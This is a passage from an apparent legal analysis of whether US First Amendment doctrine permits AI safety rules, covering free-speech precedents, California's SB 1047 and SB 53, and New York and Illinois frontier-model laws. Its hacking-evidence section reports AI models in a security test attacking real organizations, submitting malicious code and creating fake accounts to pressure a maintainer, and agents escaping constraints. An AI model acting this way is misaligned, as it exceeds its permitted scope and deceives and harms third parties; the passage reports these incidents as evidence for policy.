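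The studies were weak because most found only correlations and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." The state's main expert had testified that violent television had effects of about the same size, and that even Bugs Bunny cartoons had them. California restricted neither, and Scalia thought that was enough by itself to defeat the law. The industry's voluntary ratings also kept many violent games away from children. About 20% of those under 17 could still buy them, but the Court held that a state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goal.

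According to the law review article *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, the Court had never before used the phrase "direct causal link" in a free speech case. Four justices used it again a year later in *United States v. Alvarez*, which struck down a federal law against lying about military medals.

The Court had been much more lenient in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), its second decision on the law that made cable companies carry local television channels. Congress had predicted that cable companies would otherwise drop many local stations, which would then decline or fail. In 1994, the Court had sent the case back for more evidence. Another 18 months of fact-finding produced tens of thousands of pages, but the evidence was still mixed, since the number of stations and their advertising revenue had kept growing without the rule. The Court still upheld the law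 5–4, asking only whether Congress had reached a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence. It added that this deference matters especially for industries going through rapid technological change.

In *Brown*, Scalia refused to apply *Turner*, the precedent a safety regulator would like to use, because the cable law in *Turner* was content-neutral and faced only intermediate scrutiny. *Holder* is more useful to a regulator because the Court deferred to the government's predictions about a law it treated as content-based. Nobody had shown that teaching international law to a terrorist group had led to an attack. The government relied on Congress's finding that any contribution to such groups helps their crimes, and on a State Department official's sworn statement supporting that finding. The Court accepted that even peaceful help could free up money for violence and make a group look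 legitimate.

Three dissenters wanted specific evidence that the plaintiffs' teaching would support attacks. The majority called this "a dangerous requirement" and explained that national security officials must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence." Officials don't have to prove every step in their reasoning, it said, before a court gives weight to their conclusions.

The prediction in *Holder*, however, was unusually easy to believe. One of the groups had fought an insurgency that killed more than 22,000 people, and the law applied only to people who knew whom they were helping. The law prohibited teaching a "specific skill" but not general knowledge, and people could still speak in a group's favor on their own. An AI law could use the same distinction between skills and general knowledge, but it could not as easily rely on a list of dangerous recipients.

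### What the 2025 decisions add

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the company argued that China had better ways to spy and so was unlikely to use the app to collect Americans' data. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction that China might do so, even if it had not yet. The company also proposed alternatives, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court replied that under intermediate scrutiny a law doesn't fail merely because a less restrictive measure might work well enough.

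An AI regulator can use the Court's reasoning in the TikTok case to defend a rule about computing power or the theft of model weights. That reasoning is less helpful for defending a rule that requires models to refuse certain requests. The Court treated the TikTok law as content-neutral partly because TikTok couldn't avoid it by changing what appeared on the app, but a developer complies with a refusal rule by changing what its model tells people. The justices also warned that their ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

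Two other opinions in the case suggest that predictions can sometimes satisfy a stricter test. The federal appeals court in Washington had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but found that it served a compelling interest and fit the problem. He stressed that officials had spent years negotiating with TikTok and exploring other solutions before Congress acted.

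The Court also decided the case without looking at the government's classified evidence, and Gorsuch wrote that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns." If the government keeps its tests of frontier models secret, it may therefore have to defend a safety law using only the evidence it is willing to publish.

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Texas case about age checks, offers limited support for AI safety rules. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that singled out sexual material, but its reasoning depended on minors having no right to material that is obscene for them. Texas could therefore require proof of age, and any burden on adults was incidental. A similar AI rule might reserve detailed answers about dangerous viruses for users who prove that they work in a laboratory. *Paxton* wouldn't support restricting most of those answers, because adults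 have a right to read about viruses whether or not they work in a laboratory. It would better support restricting instructions that a court is willing to treat as part of a crime.

In the same opinion, the majority wrote that strict scrutiny should be fatal to a law "absent truly extraordinary circumstances." It chose the milder test partly to avoid weakening strict scrutiny by letting ordinary laws pass it. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, which they considered highly rigorous but not fatal. A government defending a rule against bioweapon instructions could meet either version of the test if it persuaded a court that the threat of a man-made pandemic is extraordinary. It would also need evidence that AI models add to that threat.

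### The evidence on hacking

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI gave several models a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

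AISI (2026) reported that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorized actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%.

A developer would point out that AISI deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the safeguards against hacking, and AISI acknowledged that these choices partly enabled the behavior. The developer could also argue that the model thought it was attacking a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation by recreating the exercise in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were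 simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper also reports similar results in models from other companies, so a government's case wouldn't have to depend on one faulty product.

The government could also cite other incidents, including the July escape of OpenAI's agents. Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed cases in which their models escaped constraints during hacking tests. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month.

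It is less clear how much more dangerous the newest models are. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but no clear practical gain in its ability to discover them.

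This record shows that agents attack computers and deceive people without permission, which would probably satisfy even *Brown*'s requirement of an actual problem. It supports rules on what agents may do, which are the least vulnerable to a speech challenge. But it is much weaker evidence on whether a chatbot's explanation will help a person carry out an attack.

### The evidence on biological weapons

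For biological weapons, the government would have to rely on evidence from experiments rather than incidents. Anthropic described one such experiment in its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for the model Claude Opus 4. Participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

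A larger experiment with actual laboratory work found much less benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Their tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

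The second experiment is better evidence about what people can do, because someone can write a good plan and still fail to grow cells. A developer relying on *Brown* would make it the center of its defense. The government would answer that few people in either group succeeded, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect, and that both experiments used models from 2025. Stronger models might help more, and a terrorist group might include someone with laboratory training. A court applying *Turner* could accept that inference as reasonable, while a court applying *Brown* might see only ambiguous proof.

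### If the same information is available elsewhere

The developer would next argue that its model only repeats what anyone can find in a library or through a search engine. If so, the rule restricts speech without making anyone safer. The government lost this way in the Progressive case, when newspapers printed the bomb secret it was trying to suppress. A court applying strict scrutiny might also ask why the law restricts AI models but not textbooks, much as Scalia asked why California had ignored cartoons.

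The government could reply that a model does more than find documents. It can combine scattered sources, leave out the mistaken ones and help a user work out why an experiment failed. The internet-only groups in the two biology experiments are therefore legally relevant, because comparing them with the groups that used a model measures what the model adds to sources the law does not restrict. The first experiment suggests that it adds a lot to planning, while the second leaves open whether it adds anything in the laboratory.

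The plaintiffs in *Holder* lost even though other lawyers could presumably have taught the same international law. The Court focused on what the help would do for its recipients. But the other source of dangerous help may be another AI model, as in the dispute over Fable, so the rule would be easier to defend if it covered every model that provides that help, whatever its size.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

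One possible federal law would require developers to take reasonable steps to stop their models from giving specific, usable help with making or releasing a weapon that could kill thousands of people. It would exempt general science, history and policy debate, and it would let developers give verified laboratories fuller answers. Another possible federal law would forbid models from producing "harmful" output.

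| Step | Narrow weapons duty | Broad ban on "harmful" output |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Preventing mass deaths, which is compelling | Preventing any harm, which could include offense or bad advice |
| Evidence | Experiments and expert judgment, with mixed results | No body of evidence covers every kind of harm |
| Fit | Would block some lawful questions about biology and chemistry | Would block much lawful speech on medicine, law and politics |
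| Alternatives | Screening of DNA orders, prosecutions and voluntary safeguards, all with gaps | Separate rules for each serious danger |
| Under strict scrutiny | Uncertain; it probably needs the deference shown in *Holder* | Almost certain to fail |
| Under intermediate scrutiny | Likely to survive | Likely to fail |

Under strict scrutiny, the narrow rule would be most vulnerable to the argument that measures that restrict less speech would be enough. But screening synthetic DNA orders does nothing about chemical weapons or about a buyer who finds a less careful seller, and prosecutors can stop an attack only if they learn of it in time. The government would have to show, with evidence about each alternative, that a serious danger remains after it has used them all.

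Developers would add that they already block dangerous answers voluntarily, as game companies already rated their games. But if one developer in five has no safeguards, a would-be terrorist can use that developer's model, whereas a rating system that misses one sale in five only lets some teenagers play violent games. A company can also drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it loses customers over it.

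The narrow rule would still block far more innocent questions than dangerous ones, because so few people want to build weapons. Suppose that one in a million questions about dangerous viruses comes from someone planning an attack, and that a filter stops that question but also wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It would block about 10,000 innocent questions for each dangerous one. Under intermediate scrutiny, a judge wouldn't strike down the rule because of that ratio alone. The judge would ask whether the rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary, which depends on whether a more accurate filter exists and whether blocked scientists can quickly get their answers some other way. Under strict scrutiny, the developer would have a strong argument against the rule based on the same numbers.

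The broad ban fails even with better evidence. *Brown* reaffirmed that a legislature can't create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that its social costs outweigh its value. A ban on "harmful" output would do that for every subject. The word "harmful" is also vague. In *Holder*, the Court praised Congress for defining its terms and contrasted them with words such as "annoying" and "indecent," which had led it to strike down earlier laws. Depending on who was in office, an official could call a model's answer about abortion, vaccines or immigration harmful. The ban would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because it would restrict a great deal of speech that has nothing to do with catastrophe.

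A court could therefore accept everything the government claims about biological weapons and still strike down the broad ban. If Congress put both rules in one law, it would be wise to write the law so that the narrow rule remains in force if a court strikes down the broad one.

### Harms that have never happened

No court has considered an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, and a causation test works badly for such an event. Scientists can compare children who play violent games with children who don't, but a similar study of AI-assisted pandemics would require many countries to have suffered one, and even one would be the disaster that the law exists to prevent.

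Suppose the chance of an attack that kills a million people is 0.02% a year without a rule and 0.01% with it. The rule would save an average of 100 lives a year, more than many safety regulations do. But the chance of no attack in 50 years would be about 99% without the rule and 99.5% with it, so the records from those years would probably contain no evidence that the rule had done anything.

Defenders of regulation would ask courts to look for proof of the steps toward a catastrophe instead of the catastrophe itself. A study can measure whether a model helps people grow a virus, but not how often that leads to a pandemic. *Holder* supports this approach, because the Court described the terrorism law as preventive and didn't require proof that the plaintiffs' help would cause an attack. Defenders can also argue that a small effect matters when the harm is enormous, whereas in *Brown* both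 the effects and the harm were small.

Opponents would answer that this reasoning can justify almost any restriction, because a large enough imagined harm outweighs any doubt about its likelihood. Four justices reasoned similarly in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the overthrow of the government. Those justices weighed the gravity of the danger, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. The Court later adopted the incitement rule, which makes such advocacy much harder to punish.

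The history is a good reason to distrust forecasts about the effects of ideas, since the government can always describe a political movement as a threat to the nation. It is a weaker objection to restricting weapon instructions, which don't persuade anyone to want a weapon. Researchers can also test whether instructions work, but they couldn't test whether reading Marx leads to revolution. The opponents are right, though, that the government needs evidence that the restricted speech makes the harm more likely, however large the harm could be. With the public evidence from late 2026, the government could make a reasonable case that current models add to the biological danger, but it couldn't offer the kind of proof that *Brown* required.

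The outcome may therefore depend on how much a judge defers, and Congress would have an advantage over the states. *Turner*, *Holder* and *TikTok* all concerned federal laws, and the last two rested on national security and foreign affairs, which are mainly federal responsibilities. California received no deference in *Brown*, though that was because the Court applied the strict test, not because California is a state. A state that regulates frontier models would have to explain why judges should trust its predictions about terrorism, usually without access to federal intelligence.

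## The First Amendment fight over California's SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, that aimed to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no court ruled on it. Opponents had already argued that the bill restricted speech. Lawmakers rewrote it several times during that debate, so some objections fit one version much better than another.

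### What the bill required

The March version applied to "covered models," meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as such a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis. Wiener put the largest models of the time at about a tenth of that size. The bill was concerned with "hazardous capabilities." A model had one if it could be used to cause any of these harms, and if causing the harm would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

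- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out these capabilities, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes that other people might make later. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. If not, it could still train the model, but it had to guard it against theft, write a safety protocol, follow official guidance and be able to shut down the model and its copies. It also could not train or release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one of the listed harms.

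The state attorney general could sue violators. The penalty could be up to 10% of what the developer had spent on the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. After a harm or an imminent threat, a judge could also order the developer to shut the model down or delete its weights. The committee's staff did not discuss the First Amendment in their 38 pages.

### Five months of amendments

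The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing a provision that let developers avoid the other duties by certifying a model as safe, and Wiener accepted the change. The committee also limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and replaced the instruction to "refrain" from a risky release with a plain prohibition.

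Wiener made larger changes on August 15, which Calvin listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and the bill no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies. Developers now had to take "reasonable care," the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. In July, Anthropic had asked the legislature to hold companies responsible for catastrophes rather than enforce rules before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

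The table compares the March version with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text both houses passed at the end of August.

| Provision | March version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs |
| Developer's safety statement | Certification to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury | Statement to the attorney general, due within 30 days after release |
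| Risky release | Developer must "refrain" | Prohibited |
| Main fines | For any violation | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Publication | Price schedule, if the developer sells access to the model | Redacted safety protocol and yearly audit report |

### Model weights as protected code

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the fullest early case that the bill restricted speech. *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (Rinehart 2024) relied on the encryption cases *Bernstein* and *Junger* to argue that software is speech. It also drew on John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who thinks a company may have a First Amendment right to train a large model on any data it obtained without breaking copyright law or a contract. Villasenor called the idea untested.

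The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, cited *Reno* and *Brown* on its campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* as proof that programming language is protected. Those cases protected online content and video games, and neither ruling depended on whether the underlying code was speech. *Bernstein* and *Junger* are more relevant, but both concerned source code rather than model weights.

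Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), three law professors, replied to the speech objection in June 2024 with *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the objection was "quite weak." They argued that no human writes a model's weights, and that leading experts needed months of work and a great deal of computing power to begin making sense of one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication when someone intends a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it, and publishing weights seldom meets either condition. They also argued that the bill restricted weights because of what weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code.

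The weights objection applied to both versions of the bill, since both could stop a developer from publishing its weights. Salib and colleagues acknowledged this. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, but it can't do so once strangers have downloaded the weights. Salib and colleagues considered the restriction acceptable because a developer that could certify its model as safe remained free to publish it. The Assembly committee considered removing that certification 11 days after their essay appeared. Their point still mostly holds, because the final version allowed publication unless the risk was unreasonable.

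Villasenor's argument about training fits the March version of the bill better than the final one. The March version barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. The final version prohibited only risky use and release, and exempted training and testing, though developers still had to write a safety protocol before training.

Open-source developers had a more practical complaint. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) called the bill's civil and criminal liability incompatible with how open-source software works. Mozilla, which signed a separate letter of concern with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, argued that open software speeds up research and lets the public hold companies accountable. In court, these arguments would help show how heavily the bill burdened speech, but only if a judge first accepted that publishing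 model weights is speech.

### Rules about what a model may say

Critics also argued that a rule against hazardous capabilities restricts what a model may write. For example, the bill would have kept a developer from releasing a model that readily wrote detailed instructions for a biological weapon.

Salib and colleagues answered that those words aren't any person's expression. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about, or say that Paul was the best Beatle even if the user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. They therefore treated a general-purpose model as a tool for expression rather than as speech. They agreed that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

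They expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most to a safety rule. The Supreme Court has accepted preserving access to broadcast television and preventing petty crime as substantial interests, so preventing mass casualties would easily qualify. They also thought the bill was narrow enough, because it targeted only the harmful use of hazardous capabilities.

Salib and colleagues then considered a harder case, in which California required "red teaming," where experts try to get a model to misbehave, and the experts persuaded a model to design a new biological weapon. If the developer couldn't prevent this, it would have to shelve the model until safety research improved. They thought this wouldn't violate the First Amendment. They compared it to a "burn ban" in a wildfire-prone state during a dry year, which is constitutional even though protesters can't burn effigies for a while.

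The comparison works better for a model that attacks a power grid than for one that writes weapon instructions, because the danger of instructions lies in their content.

The output objection therefore applied to both versions, and two clauses in the final one made it easier to argue. One listed a model's "precise instructions" for a cyberattack among the possible causes of a critical harm. The other excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion narrowed the bill and partly answered the complaint that AI models only repeat what is in the library, but to apply it, a judge would have to compare the model's output with other sources. Calvin explained that harm would still count if a model expertly synthesized obscure virology papers into a usable weapon, even if anyone could download the papers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy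 and Consumer Protection called its own earlier version of the exclusion "imperfect," partly because the information online might have come from another advanced AI model.

Salib and colleagues argued that even if AI outputs were speech, dangerous help would "almost certainly" fall into a category that the government may restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or material help to foreign terrorists. That is too confident, since neither example fits an answer given to a curious student. The bill's high thresholds are a better defense. A law limited to mass casualties, $500 million losses and comparable disasters has a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny and at least some chance under strict scrutiny.

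### Certification as a prior restraint

The Chamber of Progress called the bill an unconstitutional prior restraint "on the creation of speech – in this case, code." A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce described the certification as a catch-22, since developers couldn't know whether a model was safe until they had trained it, and couldn't train it until they had certified its safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill. By the committee's reading, developers had to determine whether they could certify a model, and those that couldn't could still train it with safeguards in place.

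That reply also weakens the prior restraint claim. The developer made its own determination, and no official had to approve the model. After training, the developer could file the certification up to 30 days after release. The Frontier Model Division could review certifications and advise the attorney general about violations, but the Senate staff's list of the division's duties did not include rejecting a model.

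The objection was stronger against the version the Assembly committee proposed in June. The committee insisted that the bill was not a licensing regime, but it added a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. An auditor who can hold up a release has much of the power of a licensing official, so a court that regarded the model as speech would have asked about the auditor's deadlines and standards and the developer's right to appeal. The final version instead required yearly audits, which developers didn't have to complete before releasing a model.

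Salib and colleagues conceded that some versions of the bill or its regulations could fail even intermediate scrutiny. Their examples were a policy of rejecting every safety certification without reading it, and standards deliberately set too high for any developer to meet. They called these cases extreme and saw no sign that California would try either. Unattainable standards were the more realistic danger under the March version, because developers that couldn't certify a model had to follow the Division's guidance. The final version only required developers to consider guidance from the state and other bodies.

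The critics could have made a stronger prior restraint argument against the bill's injunction provision. Every version let the attorney general ask a judge for an injunction. If the judge considered a model speech, an order to keep it off the market would face the heavy presumption against prior restraints applied in the Pentagon Papers case. Removing shutdown and deletion from the list of remedies did not fully solve this problem, because the final version also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate."

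After the amendments, Rinehart (2024) argued in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* that requiring a kill switch "inherently involves the First Amendment." But requiring developers to be able to turn a model off doesn't restrict anyone's speech, just as requiring an emergency stop button on a printing press wouldn't. The speech claim would arise if the state ordered a developer to use the switch.

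### Vague harms and cautious developers

Many opponents worried that developers couldn't tell what the bill required. The Chamber of Progress warned that a developer would have to imagine every harm that any user of any app built on its model might cause, and could face up to four years in prison for perjury if it got this wrong. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* objected that developers would be signing a statement about the unlimited future. *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* warned that a jury might decide years later that safeguards adopted in good faith had not been "reasonable."

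The Senate committee's staff partly agreed, calling the early language "arguably overly vague." That version excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it promptly and stopped operating the model. But it still attached a criminal penalty to a prediction that a developer might have to make before building the model.

The Chamber of Progress quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball pointed out that the developer cannot know what the email is for. The example shows why a nervous developer might make its model refuse harmless requests, much as the bookseller in *Smith* might have stocked fewer books. But it is a poor example of what the bill covered, even in March, because a hacker can get help with English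 from many sources. For the final version to apply, the model would have had to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, and the attack would have had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

In September, Rinehart discussed the "reasonable care" standard. Under a formula often used in negligence law, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident it would prevent multiplied by the resulting loss. Rinehart quoted a blog reader who applied this formula to the end of the world. If the loss is $100 trillion and the probability is 10%, a company would have to take any precaution costing less than $10 trillion. The reader added that real lawsuits would concern smaller disasters, since nobody would be left to sue if the world ended. If the loss is $500 million and the probability is one in 1,000, the company would only have to take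 precautions costing less than $500,000.

Vagueness was a serious objection to the March version of SB 1047, but the August amendments made it much weaker. They removed the perjury penalty, listed factors for judging reasonable care and limited the main fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The final bill kept a catch-all for harms of "comparable severity". Courts would examine that phrase strictly only if they decided the bill restricted speech, because ordinary product makers are routinely held to the reasonable care standard.

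The amendments also strengthened the objection that the bill compelled developers to speak. The March version required those selling access to a model to publish their prices, but let them send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The final bill dropped the price schedules and required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explains that forcing a company to publish information about its products regulates its speech. Developers also had to give the attorney general their own assessment of the catastrophes their models might cause, which is closer to the opinions at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta* than to a count of computer chips. A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, that also required developers to publish information.

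### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom did not mention the First Amendment or any other constitutional objection when he explained the veto. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported the same grounds.

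Newsom accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state has no role in addressing the national security risks of AI. He praised the state's "intellectual freedom," but only as a reason for its lead in AI.

Free speech concerns or political pressure may still have influenced Newsom privately. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. But he wrote that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, and he named misinformation and deepfakes among the risks that lawmakers had addressed that year. Laws on those subjects raise more obvious speech problems than SB 1047 did, so if the First Amendment had been his main worry, he would have had more reason to hesitate over them.

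The approach Newsom preferred could also have made a safety law harder to defend in court. He suggested the state might judge a chatbot by its "actual risks," which would mostly mean evaluating its answers, whereas a computing threshold applies regardless of a model's output.

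## Speech objections to state frontier AI laws since 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose another way to regulate frontier models. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 leaves that decision to developers but makes them explain publicly how they judge and manage the risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called this "a very light-touch approach."

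New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as using "the same core regulatory template."

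Under these laws, no official decides whether the public may use a model, so the prior restraint objection to SB 1047 mostly doesn't apply to them. But requiring a company to publish its view of its own risks is compelled speech, which the First Amendment also limits.

### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce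 these risks, along with a report on each new model.

New York's final law exempts academic research and omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists the law's penalties. Illinois went further by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start a year after the rest of the law.

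The table shows the laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Similar to California | Similar to California |
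| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model, including summaries of risk assessments | Safety plan; transparency reports | Safety framework; report on each new model; audit results |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | Separate maximums for first and later violations |
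| State approval before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 still affects releases in two ways. A developer must publish its report on a new model by the day it releases the model. A large developer must also comply with its own framework, so if it promises not to release a model that crosses a set danger threshold and then releases one, the state can seek a fine. The developer writes that promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is much less restrictive than a licensing requirement, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep a developer's promises to a minimum.

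The California legislature also removed features that would have made the bill easier to attack. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it dropped independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Developers send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state confidentially, instead of publishing the summaries. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Without that exemption, a company could be fined for an honest forecast that turned out wrong.

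### When a duty to publish compels speech

The lenient test for required disclosures comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention the costs. If a required statement falls outside this test, for instance because it isn't purely factual and uncontroversial, courts apply the stricter *Central Hudson* test to commercial speech and usually strict scrutiny to other speech.

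Whether *Zauderer* applies depends largely on whether the required disclosure is "uncontroversial." In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required at pregnancy centers opposed to abortion. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have since rejected required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. An AI developer could argue that scientists disagree at least as much about whether its model might help cause a catastrophe.

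Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are more direct signs that speech objections to these laws could succeed. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the case about reports on risks to children, the court applied strict scrutiny even though companies had to show the reports only to the state. Keeping a risk assessment confidential therefore doesn't by itself remove the speech problem.

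*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated posts, using categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court again applied strict scrutiny and ruled for the company, but it suggested that a state could require companies to publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

That suggestion helps SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe its own approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity and internal governance, but sets no standard for the approach itself. The legislature found that the leading developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. Much of the law therefore resembles an order to post an existing policy, though a challenger could use the same finding to argue that California doesn't need to compel publication.

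The risk assessment summaries that SB 53 requires are closer to the reports in *NetChoice*, because a developer has to judge what might go wrong. But the children's law in that case required companies to decide which speech was harmful. Most of SB 53's catastrophic risks involve cyberattacks, crimes or loss of control, so a developer can assess them without judging anyone's opinions.

### Facts and forecasts in the climate case

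A third Ninth Circuit ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is probably the best guide to SB 53, although it concerns a challenge to two California climate disclosure laws. A divided panel issued the ruling on November 9, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel decided only which claims were likely to succeed.

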